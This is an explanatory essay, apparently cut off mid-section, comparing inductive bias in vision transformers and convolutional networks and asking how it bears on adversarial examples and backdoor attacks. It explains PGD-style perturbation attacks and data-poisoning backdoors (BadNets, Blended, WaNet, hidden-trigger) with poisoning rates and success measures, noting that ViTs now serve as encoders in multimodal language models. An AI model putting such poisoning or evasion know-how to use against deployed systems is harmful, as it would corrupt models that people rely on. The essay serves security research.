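# Inductive bias in vision transformers and convolutional networks, and what it does to adversarial and backdoor vulnerability

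## How the two networks read an image, and what adversarial and backdoor attacks are

Convolutional neural networks and vision transformers are the two main families of neural network for recognising images. Convolutional networks, the older family, dominated the field through the 2010s. They combine each pixel with its near neighbours first and take in wider areas only in later layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), applying the transformer, an architecture first designed for translating text, to images with as few changes as they could. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and every patch can affect every other from the first layer. It therefore has less inductive bias than a convolutional network, meaning fewer built-in preferences among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

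Vision transformers and convolutional networks are both vulnerable to two kinds of attack. An attacker can create an adversarial example by slightly altering an image at test time so that the network misclassifies it. An attacker can also tamper with training to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain mark appears in an image. Whether a network's design matters to either attack depends on how it processes an image, so it helps to follow one image through both networks.

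### A photograph in a convolutional network

A colour image 224 pixels on a side is the usual input for ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A network receives the image as a block of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights, to an image. It places a filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats this. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a network whose first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter covers all three colours, so it has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. It moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) and produces a 112 by 112 map of responses, one for each of its 12,544 positions.

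Each filter uses the same weights at all of those positions. As a result, the 64 filters have 9,408 weights in total, instead of the roughly 118 million they would have with separate weights for each position. This weight sharing also means that a pattern at the left of the picture produces the same response as the identical pattern at the right.

ResNet-50 then shrinks each map to 56 by 56 by pooling, which keeps the largest response in each 3 by 3 square, again moving two steps at a time. Later convolutions with a stride of 2 reduce the maps to 28, 14 and then 7 on a side, while the number of maps grows to 2,048. The network then averages each map over its 49 positions, and a last linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into a score for each class.

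A unit's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can influence it, and early in this process that part is very small. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) show in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters give a receptive field of 5 by 5, and three give 7 by 7. Three such layers have 27C² weights for C channels, while a single layer of 7 by 7 filters has 49C², which is one reason designers stack small filters. Striding and pooling make the receptive field grow faster, but after ten convolutional layers of ResNet-50 it is still only 35 by 35 pixels, so a change in the far corner of the photograph cannot yet affect the unit.

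### The same photograph in a vision transformer

The vision transformer, or ViT, first cuts the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For an image of height H and width W and a patch of side P, the number of patches is N = HW/P², here 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies them by a learned matrix, the embedding, to get the patch's token, a vector of D numbers (768 in the Base model). This step is equivalent to a convolution whose filters are as large as the patches and do not overlap (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022, *A ConvNet for the 2020s*), so the two designs differ only in the steps that follow.

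The transformer's layers process the tokens without regard to their order, so the network adds to each token a learned vector for its place in the grid, called the position embedding. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the list, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image, but the final layer makes its prediction from this token alone, so information from the patches must reach it through attention.

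Self-attention is the operation that moves information between them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form that ViT still uses:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Let X be the matrix of tokens, with 197 rows and D columns. Three learned matrices turn it into Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. Each token's rows in Q, K and V are its query, key and value, all of length d. Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged, so QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. The softmax exponentiates each entry and rescales every row to add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens.

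Dividing by √d keeps the dot products in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Large dot products would make the softmax put almost all the weight on one token, and the gradients that drive learning would nearly vanish. In ViT-Base, d is 64, so the dot products are divided by 8.

ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, joins their outputs and projects them back to D numbers per token. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The model stacks twelve of these blocks, and a linear layer turns the final class token into class scores.

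After training, a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. A transformer's learned matrices are also fixed, but it computes the weights for averaging tokens from the image itself. Changing one patch changes its key, which changes the attention weights between all the tokens in that layer. This difference in mechanism is a reason to suspect that the two designs might fail differently under attack.

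### The models that recur

ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced them because networks without shortcuts got worse with depth. One with 34 layers had a higher error than one with 18, even on the training data. VGG, by Simonyan and Zisserman, is an older and simpler design with 3 by 3 filters throughout, five pooling steps and no shortcuts. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) introduced BiT, a very large ResNet with different normalisation layers. Its three versions were trained on 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million images. Researchers often use BiT to represent convolutional networks in comparisons with ViTs trained on equally large datasets.

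ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows most of the transformer's features except attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and changed it step by step, using non-overlapping patches at the input, 7 by 7 filters and fewer activation functions. Their first step changed only the training recipe and raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. When their network passed the comparable transformer, its accuracy was 81.4%, and the new recipe accounted for about half of the total gain. A comparison between an old ResNet and a new transformer therefore reflects differences in training recipe as well as architecture.

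A transformer label such as ViT-B/16 gives the model's size (Small, Base, Large or Huge) and the side length of each patch in pixels. ViT-B has 86 million parameters and ViT-L has 307 million. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but a different training procedure. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained it on ImageNet alone in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, whereas the original ViT needed far larger datasets to do well. DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, is their counterpart to ResNet-50. Some DeiT models also learn from the outputs of a convolutional "teacher" and may acquire some of its inductive biases.

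*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) moves the transformer back towards convolution. It starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches. The windows shift between layers so that information can cross their borders, and neighbouring patches merge as the network gets deeper. For a 224-pixel image, the grid shrinks from 56 patches on a side to 28, 14 and 7, the same sizes as in a ResNet.

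The last three models are useful because each changes a different part of the transformer. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) presents CaiT as a deeper ViT. CaiT adds the class token only in the final layers, where the token collects information from the patches and sends none back. PatchConvNet, from *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021), does its main processing with convolutions on a constant 14 by 14 grid and uses attention only once, at the end, in place of average pooling. *ResMLP* (Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron, 2021) replaces self-attention with a linear layer across the patches. Every patch can still reach every other in one step, but the weights no longer depend on the image. Comparing ViT with ResMLP therefore tests the effect of attention much more than that of global mixing.

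### Adversarial examples

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let L(x, y) be the network's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, write the attacker's problem in the usual way:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε is the limit on that change. Papers tend to give ε as a fraction such as 4/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the fraction applies to those values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by up to four steps, about 1.6% of the range, but all 150,528 values in the photograph may move at once, each in the direction that does the most harm.

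Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for such an x′. It computes how the loss changes with each value in the image, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any that have crossed the limit, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step. AutoAttack is a more demanding test that combines four attacks: two variants of PGD that need no hand-tuning, an optimisation-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

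Such a test measures robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. A stronger attack can find errors that a weaker one missed, so robust accuracy under FGSM is at best an optimistic estimate. A figure at a limit of 1/255 is also hardly comparable with one at 4/255.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the source, and tries it on another, the target, whose weights may be secret. Shao and colleagues also use transfer attacks to check their white-box results. A network's gradients can be so uninformative that PGD fails even though many adversarial examples exist. If perturbations computed on another network succeed where PGD failed,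 the network's apparent robustness was an artefact of its gradients.

A different threat model limits the area of the change but not its strength. The attacker can rewrite one small region completely but must leave the rest of the image alone, so the region's position relative to the transformer's 16-pixel grid may matter. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network on them.

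### Backdoors

An adversarial example exploits the function a network has already learned, whereas a backdoor attack changes that function. The backdoor attacker wants the network to behave normally on ordinary images but assign images containing a particular trigger to a chosen target class. Two numbers measure the attack's success. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on unaltered test images, and it should stay unchanged or the victim may become suspicious. Attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

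The attacker usually plants the rule by altering some of the training data. The share altered, called the poisoning rate, can be tiny. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues add 600 poisoned images to ImageNet, a rate of about 0.05%. They compute the attack success rate on one source class at a time and average it over ten pairs of source and target classes. Other experiments may put the trigger on images of every class, so two success rates are comparable only when the experiments use the same poisoning rate and choose test images the same way.

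Poisoning comes in two forms. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and changes its label to the target, so a person looking through the data could spot the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, every image has a label that looks correct.

Four attacks appear again and again in the comparisons:

- BadNets pastes a small visible patch onto some training images and relabels them as the target class. It is the simplest patch trigger.
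- Blended attacks mix a faint second picture into the whole image and also change the label.
- WaNet bends the image slightly, so that the trigger is a subtle distortion of every region. Its labels are dirty as well.
- Hidden-trigger attacks are clean-label. The poisoned images look like the target class, but the network's internal features for them resemble those of triggered images, and the trigger itself first appears at test time.

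Blended and WaNet triggers alter the whole image. A patch trigger covers part of the transformer's grid, and is patch-aligned if it covers exactly one input patch. The 30 by 30 pixel trigger in Subramanya and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack is larger than a patch and overlaps four to nine patches, depending on its position.

The attacker's powers vary here too. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates attackers who can only alter data from those who also control training. It places BadNets and Blended in the first group and WaNet in the second. Subramanya and colleagues, however, simply add WaNet images to the training set, so the same attack name can refer to a stronger attacker in one paper than in another.

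### Why the comparison matters now

Besides classifying images, ViTs now typically serve as the image encoder in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text. The encoder turns a picture into vectors that the language model can process. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) describes ViTs as the standard encoder backbone, trained with CLIP or SigLIP, two methods that match images with their captions, and gives Kimi-2.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL as examples of models that build on SigLIP. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders that include versions of SigLIP2, MetaCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, which are also ViTs.

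*Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) lists ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, among the encoders in use, and *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes convolutional encoders, especially ResNets, as still widely used. None of these papers counts deployed systems, so the transformer's exact share is unknown. But the trend toward transformers is clear enough, and a weakness peculiar to ViTs would now affect much more than image classification. If a designer replaces a convolutional network with a vision transformer and keeps the data and training the same, does the model become any easier or harder to fool with an adversarial example or to infect with a backdoor?

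## What inductive bias is, and in what sense vision transformers have less of it

Many functions fit the training images equally well but disagree on new ones, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing among them. Tom Mitchell called that basis a bias in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Gordon and DesJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote his definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

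Gordon and DesJardins illustrate inductive bias with a learner that has to predict which toy blocks will stay put on a table. It has seen a blue cube, which stayed, and a red sphere, which rolled off. "Blue blocks stay" and "cubes stay" both fit these observations. The two rules give different predictions for a blue sphere, and only a prior preference for shape over colour leads to the right one. On another problem, the same preference could lead to the wrong answer. They point to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average over all possible problems. A bias is therefore useful or harmful only for a particular kind of problem.

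### Restrictions, preferences and where they come from

Some biases limit which hypotheses a learner can express. Gordon and DesJardins call such a bias strong if it leaves few hypotheses, and correct if the true answer is among them. A bias can be strong without being correct. For example, if the true rule is "cubes stay", a learner that can describe blocks only by colour has few hypotheses to search but cannot express the true one.

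Other biases rank the hypotheses without ruling any out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls these soft biases and illustrates them with polynomials. A learner restricted to quadratic curves cannot fit a more complicated curve however much data it gets, whereas one with polynomials up to the 15th order can. If training penalises the higher-order coefficients more heavily, the flexible learner still picks a straight line when the data lie on one. In Wilson's experiments, this penalised learner did at least as well as the restricted one at every data size.

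Convolutional networks are Wilson's main example of a restriction. The designer starts with a network in which every input connects to every output, deletes the long-range connections and forces the remaining ones to share weights. Training cannot restore the deleted connections. A soft version would keep every connection but penalise long-range connections and differences between weights that a convolution would share.

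Inductive bias comes from training as well as architecture. The optimiser and its penalties favour some solutions over others. Data augmentation trains a network on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each image under the same label, which pushes it towards functions that ignore those changes. Pre-training on 300 million photographs also gives a network a strong bias when it starts its next task, whatever its architecture. The common claim that vision transformers have less inductive bias concerns the architecture alone. After pre-training and heavy augmentation, a ViT may well have a stronger bias about images than a convolutional network that starts from random weights.

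### Locality and translation equivariance, counted in weights

Take a layer that receives one number at each of the 196 positions in a 14 by 14 grid and returns one number at each position. The most general linear layer of this kind is

y_p = Σ_q M_{p,q} x_q

where p and q are positions. The table M has 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights, and a real layer needs that many for every pair of an input channel and an output channel.

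Locality requires M_{p,q} = 0 unless the offset q − p belongs to a small set. For a 3 by 3 filter, that set holds the nine offsets from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Translation equivariance requires

f(T_v x) = T_v f(x) for every shift v

where T_v moves an image or a feature map by v. Edges aside, a linear layer meets this condition exactly when M_{p,q} depends on q − p alone, so that it has a single weight for each offset. Either constraint can hold without the other:

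| Constraint on the layer | Weights per channel pair |
|---|---|
| None | 38,416 |
| Locality only (3 by 3 neighbourhoods) | 1,600 |
| Translation equivariance only | 729 |
| Both, as in a 3 by 3 convolution | 9 |

Self-attention has no row in this table because it does not learn M. Each head in ViT-Base learns a query matrix and a key matrix of 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights each, and uses them to compute a new 196 × 196 matrix for every image (excluding the class token). The number of learned weights would be the same for 100 positions or 1,000. Counting weights therefore shows how tightly convolution constrains a layer, but not how tightly attention does.

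Attention has a strong bias of its own, because it does not depend on the order of the tokens. *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019) calls this property equivariance to reordering. Without position embeddings, a ViT would make the same prediction for a photograph if its patches were shuffled. This bias is not specific to images, and position embeddings remove it. The network can then treat each position differently, and it has to learn which positions are neighbours.

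Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that ViT has "much less image-specific inductive bias", which is more exact than the usual shorthand that it has less inductive bias. Only the small networks that process each token separately are local and translation-equivariant. The image's two-dimensional layout is built in only when the image is cut into patches and when the position embeddings are interpolated to fit a larger image. The model learns all other spatial relations in training, after which nearby patches have similar position embeddings and the embeddings reflect the rows and columns of the grid.

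An ablation by the same team suggests that the model gains little from more built-in geometry. They fitted a linear classifier to a ViT-B/16's features using five ImageNet images per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with ordinary ones, which number the patches in a single sequence. Embeddings that encode rows and columns and embeddings that encode the distance between patches each gave 64.0%.

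### What happens as the training data grow

If a convolutional network starts with useful assumptions that a ViT has to learn, the ViT should need more data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this by pre-training models on datasets of increasing size and then fine-tuning them on ImageNet. When pre-trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the ViTs did worse than BiT ResNets, and the large ViT did worse than the smaller one.

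| Pre-training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M, 303 million images | 84.2% | 87.1% |

The ViTs also overtook the ResNets on the larger datasets. But these datasets differ in content as well as size, and the team had tuned the regularisation to help on the smaller ones. They therefore trained the models on random subsets of Google's internal JFT-300M dataset, using the same settings throughout. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than a ResNet-50, did much worse than the ResNet with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. ViT-L/16 overtook a double-width ResNet-152 in the same way.

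Results from hybrid models, which feed a ResNet's feature maps into a transformer, support the same conclusion. A small hybrid reached 84.9% on ImageNet with less than half the pre-training compute that ViT-B/16 needed for 84.2%. For ViT-L/16, the advantage had disappeared by the end of the longest training run, where the hybrid and the plain transformer both scored 87.1%.

The crossover is good evidence that convolution's constraints can substitute for training data. It doesn't reliably indicate how much data a ViT needs, since DeiT later did well on ImageNet alone with a different training recipe. It also concerns only accuracy on ordinary images, and a bias that reduces the data needed for that may not help against an attacker.

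### Convolution as a special case of attention

Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a self-attention layer with K² heads can express any convolution with a K by K filter, provided that each token is a single pixel, the layer encodes the relative positions of pixels, and the heads are wide enough for the number of output channels. For this version of attention, the proof rules out the possibility that a ViT's early disadvantage arises because attention cannot compute what a convolution computes.

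The proof works by construction. It sets the query and key matrices to zero, so that attention ignores the content of the image, and gives each head a score that depends only on the offset δ between two pixels:

score(δ) = −α‖δ − s‖²

Here s is an offset chosen for that head. The score is highest at δ = s, and as α grows, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the pixel at that offset. In 32-bit arithmetic, α = 46 is enough. Nine heads with nine different offsets pick out the nine pixels under a 3 by 3 filter. Each head's remaining matrices multiply its pixel by the matching filter weights, and the layer adds the results.

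To see what such layers learn, Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a six-layer attention network with nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images in ten classes. The heads began at random offsets and moved during training into a grid around the pixel being processed, close together in the first two layers and more widely spread in later ones. The network matched a small ResNet at 93.8% accuracy. These results are weaker evidence about ordinary ViTs because attention in that network depended on position alone. When the researchers used learned position encodings and let attention depend on image content too, accuracy fell to 87.1%, which they attributed to the network being harder to train.

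Real ViTs work on patches, and a filter near the edge of a patch needs pixels from the next one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended the theorem to this case. For filters less than twice as wide as a patch, nine heads are enough, one for the patch itself and one for each of its eight neighbours, and fewer than nine cannot express every such convolution. ViT-Base has twelve heads but still falls outside the theorem, because the construction fails with ViT's absolute position embeddings and assumes heads at least as wide as the tokens, whereas ViT-Base's are a twelfth as wide. Li and colleagues conclude that poor results on small datasets come mainly from how ViTs generalise and much less from what they can express. They trained a convolutional version of the network first and then transferred its weights to attention layers, which improved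 accuracy when data were scarce.

Seen this way, convolution is a small region within the space of functions that attention can compute, and a designer can choose how firmly to hold a network there. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes a single operation over each token's K nearest neighbours that becomes ordinary self-attention when K includes every token. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, made the choice trainable. Their model replaces the first ten of a transformer's twelve attention layers with layers whose weights are

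A_ij = (1 − σ(λ)) · softmax(content score) + σ(λ) · softmax(position score)

The position score starts in Cordonnier's convolutional form. Each head learns its own gate λ, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The gate starts at λ = 1, which gives position about 73% of the weight, and training can then move each head towards or away from convolution. ConViT therefore has a soft convolutional bias in Wilson's sense. It was more accurate than DeiT on ImageNet, and its advantage was clearest when both were trained on only part of the training set.

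Swin and ConvNeXt also fall between the original transformer and convolutional designs. Swin computes attention only within local windows, and it uses relative positions, so it treats most of the image alike. ConvNeXt borrows from transformers but keeps convolution's constraints.

| Model | Each layer mixes only nearby positions | Same rule at every position | Mixing weights depend on the image |
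|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ConvNeXt | Yes | Yes, except at the edges | No |
| Swin | Yes, within windows | Yes, except at window borders | Yes |
| ConViT | Mostly, at the start of training | Mostly, at the start of training | Yes |
| ViT, DeiT | No | No, because of position embeddings | Yes |
| ResMLP | No | No | No |

It is fair to say that ViT has less inductive bias than ResNet, but the claim is too loose for transformers and convolutional networks in general. Swin, which is also a transformer, shares more of ResNet's constraints than ViT does.

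### Equivariance in trained networks

Even ResNet is less equivariant than textbooks imply. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second response, so moving the image by two pixels moves the output by one. When the image moves by only one pixel, the layer keeps a different set of responses, and the new output may not match any shift of the old one. ResNet-50 shrinks 224 pixels to 7, a combined stride of 32, so its final map is guaranteed to shift with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels. Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches causes the same problem in a ViT. Padding adds to the problem because a filter at the border covers artificial zeros and responds differently than it would to the same pattern in the middle.

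Azulay and Weiss drew attention to the practical effect in a 2018 paper titled *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, trace much of the problem to aliasing, the distortion caused by a grid too coarse for the detail in a signal. A fine stripe pattern sampled too sparsely looks like a broad one, and when the fine pattern moves, the apparent broad pattern moves by the wrong amount or even backwards. Striding causes aliasing directly. Activation functions, which both families of network use, also cause it by creating finer detail than the grid can hold.

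To compare trained networks, Gruver and colleagues shift an image by a tiny amount t, run the network, shift the output back, and measure how fast the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x)] at t = 0

The measure is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. Class scores have no position to shift back, so for them the measure is the rate at which they change as the image moves. The researchers square this rate, divide it by the number of outputs and average it over images.

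They applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance error, and at equal accuracy, convolutional networks, ViTs and designs like ResMLP did not differ significantly. Many ViTs were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. Adding a blurring filter to a ResNet-50 to suppress aliasing reduced its error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced error more overall. One such recipe relied on mixing or splicing pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

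Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found something similar on a smaller scale. Before training, a ResNet-18's features moved with the image, as its architecture requires. After training, both the ResNet-18 and a ViT had learned to give stable outputs for shifted images, and the ViT's outputs were slightly more stable.

By contrast, *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) shifted 2,000 ImageNet images diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels and found less translation equivariance in a ViT and an MLP-Mixer, a relative of ResMLP, than in four convolutional networks. Six models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and training. The shifts were also much larger than the tiny ones in Gruver's main measure. Gruver's team found trends similar to those in its main measure with shifts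 of up to 10 pixels, so the two studies may disagree only about larger shifts. For small shifts, Gruver's 410-model study is much stronger evidence.

These findings are consistent with ViT having less bias built in, because a network can learn from data a property that its architecture does not impose. Wilson, who also worked on the 410-model study, suggests that transformers have a soft preference for functions with a compact description, and that symmetry is one way to make a function compact. Learned equivariance weakens away from the training data. Gruver and colleagues measured larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger ones on medical scans. But the gap was comparable in transformers and convolutional networks, so the built-in constraint did not protect the convolutional networks on unfamiliar data.

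### From weaker bias to vulnerability

Security papers often start from the architectural difference. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, introduce ViTs as having "significantly less inductive bias" than convolutional networks, and go on to ask what the change of architecture means for security. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, also mention the weaker bias and attribute a difference in how backdoors behave to self-attention. Both teams ran experiments and did not rest their case on the inference alone. To reach a conclusion about vulnerability from bias alone, one would need four premises:

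1. A ViT's architecture places fewer image-specific constraints on what it can compute than a convolutional network's does.
2. Training leaves enough of that difference in place for the finished networks to process images differently.
3. The remaining difference changes how a network responds to an attacker's alterations, in a predictable direction.
4. Differences in data, training recipe and model size do not outweigh this effect.

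The way the layers work is enough to show that ViT has fewer built-in constraints than ResNet. The difference is much less clear between Swin and ConvNeXt. Experiments are needed to tell whether the difference remains after training, and the results on small shifts show that it sometimes does not. Researchers have to check each property separately, because two models can be equally sensitive to shifts without relying equally on distant parts of the image.

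The predicted direction is the weakest part of the inference, because one can argue it either way. A less constrained network can fit the training images with more functions, including some that depend on faint or accidental patterns that an attacker can exploit. But convolution makes a small local pattern, such as a patch trigger, easy to detect anywhere in an image, which would make the convolutional network easier to backdoor.

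Gordon and DesJardins' distinction between strong and correct biases explains why both arguments sound reasonable. Convolution's bias is strong, and it is roughly correct for recognising objects, which usually remain the same objects when they move, but it was not designed for worst-case changes. In the linear layer described earlier, if every input x_q can change by up to ε, the output y_p can change by up to ε Σ_q |M_{p,q}|. Locality reduces the sum to nine terms but does not limit their size. Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, which would limit the change if the weights stayed fixed, but an attacker who changes the input also changes the weights, so neither design guarantees a smaller worst-case change than the other.

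Inductive bias decides only between functions that fit the training data equally well, which limits the argument further for backdoors. In dirty-label poisoning, a function that ignores the trigger gets the poisoned labels wrong, so the backdoored function fits the data better. Training therefore pushes any network flexible enough to fit those examples, whether convolutional or transformer, to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. The network's bias may still affect how many poisoned images the attack needs and exactly which pattern acts as the trigger, including whether it still works in a different position. In clean-label poisoning, a function without the backdoor can fit the labels just as well, so architecture can matter more.

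Ruling out differences in data, training recipe and model size as explanations requires controlled comparisons, which are hard to arrange. Doan and colleagues started all their models from ImageNet-21k pre-training and fine-tuned them on the same poisoned data. Even so, on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, their ViT classified 86% of clean images correctly and their VGG network 62%. If an attack succeeded more often on one of these networks, the cause could be attention or the large difference in how well the two had learned the task.

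## What global self-attention changes inside the network

Self-attention could make a trained ViT differ from a convolutional network in how far information travels in one layer and how much weight a single part of the image can receive.

### How far information travels

A ViT spans the image in one layer, while a convolutional network's receptive field grows layer by layer. After n layers of 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1, a unit's receptive field is 2n + 1 pixels wide, so spanning a 224-pixel image takes 112 layers. Striding cuts this number sharply, because each layer widens the field by (k − 1) × S pixels, where k is the filter width and S is the product of all earlier strides. Once ResNet-50 has shrunk its maps to 14 by 14, S is 16 and a 3 by 3 filter adds 32 pixels instead of 2. Its receptive field passes 224 pixels after about 35 convolutional layers.

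The receptive field shows which pixels can affect a unit, but not how much they do. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) estimated that influence from gradients averaged over 32 images. In ResNets, the region with substantial influence was small in early layers and grew gradually with depth. In ViTs, it was larger from the early layers and became much more global about halfway through the network. Each ViT token still depended heavily on its own patch because ViTs, like ResNets, have shortcut connections.

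The same team also measured attention distance, the average distance over which a head gathers information. If A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and p_i and p_j are the positions of their patches in pixels, the distance for one image with N patches is

D = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij ‖p_i − p_j‖

Raghu and colleagues averaged each head's attention distance over 5,000 images. In ViTs pre-trained on JFT-300M, the lowest layers had a mix of local and global heads, and all heads in the highest layers were global. When the large models were trained only on ImageNet, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and their accuracy was much worse. A ViT can thus learn some of a convolutional network's locality, but only with enough training data.

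To find out whether global heads also compute different features, the team used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method runs the same images through two layers and builds a table for each, K and L, showing how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of images. It then compares the tables:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC measures how similar the two tables are after centring, and CKA is 1 when they match up to scale. The features from the most local heads in a ViT's first block were the most similar to those of a ResNet's lower layers, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance rose. ViT features were also more uniform across layers than ResNet features. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the last third of the ViT's layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet.

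These results are good evidence that the trained networks work differently, but attention distance is easy to overinterpret. On a 224-pixel image, a head that spreads its weight evenly over all patches has an attention distance of just under 120 pixels. A head that puts all its weight on one patch 120 pixels away has about the same distance, although a change to that patch would affect the second head far more than the first. Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to what a network uses. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments on language models in which substituting very different attention weights hardly changed the predictions. The gradient measurements avoid this problem and also show that ViTs use more distant information.

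### How much weight one token can take

Suppose that one of a ViT's 197 tokens has a logit (the score that enters the softmax) of s for some query, and that all the others have a logit of 0. The token's weight in the average is then

w = e^s / (e^s + 196)

| Logit s | Weight of the token | Weight if s rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 5.3 | 50% | 74% |
| 8 | 94% | 98% |

A logit of 8 is possible in ViT-Base, where queries and keys have 64 components. If every component has size 1 and all the signs match, the dot product is 64, and dividing by √64 gives 8. A logit this large would almost never occur by chance, since independent random components give logits with a standard deviation of 1. But training can produce such a match, and an attacker can search for one.

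The last column shows that the weight changes fastest when the token already has about half of it. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved a general version of this. If the largest and second-largest weights in a row are w₁ and w₂, the sensitivity of the softmax is at most w₁(1 − w₁ + w₂). This bound is largest, at 1/2, when two tokens each have half the weight, and it is small when attention is nearly uniform or almost entirely on one token. A token that dominates attention can therefore make a layer more stable, if the attacker cannot alter that token.

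Convolutional networks can also let one location dominate, so the difference from attention is one of degree. If 48 of the 49 positions in one of ResNet-50's final maps hold the value 1 and the last holds a, the last contributes a/(a + 48) of the total, which is 2% at a = 1, 50% at a = 48 and 94% at a = 752. Going from 50% to 94% therefore requires an activation almost 16 times as large, whereas in attention it requires raising the logit from 5.3 to 8. But an attention head's output is an average of the tokens' values and cannot exceed the largest of them, while a pooled average keeps growing with the activation.

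Average pooling is robust to missing features. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) set 75% of the features entering ResNet-50's final pooling to zero, and the network still classified 73.6% of ImageNet images correctly. They did not test the effect of making a few features very large, which is what an attacker would want to do.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

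A function f is Lipschitz if some constant K satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y

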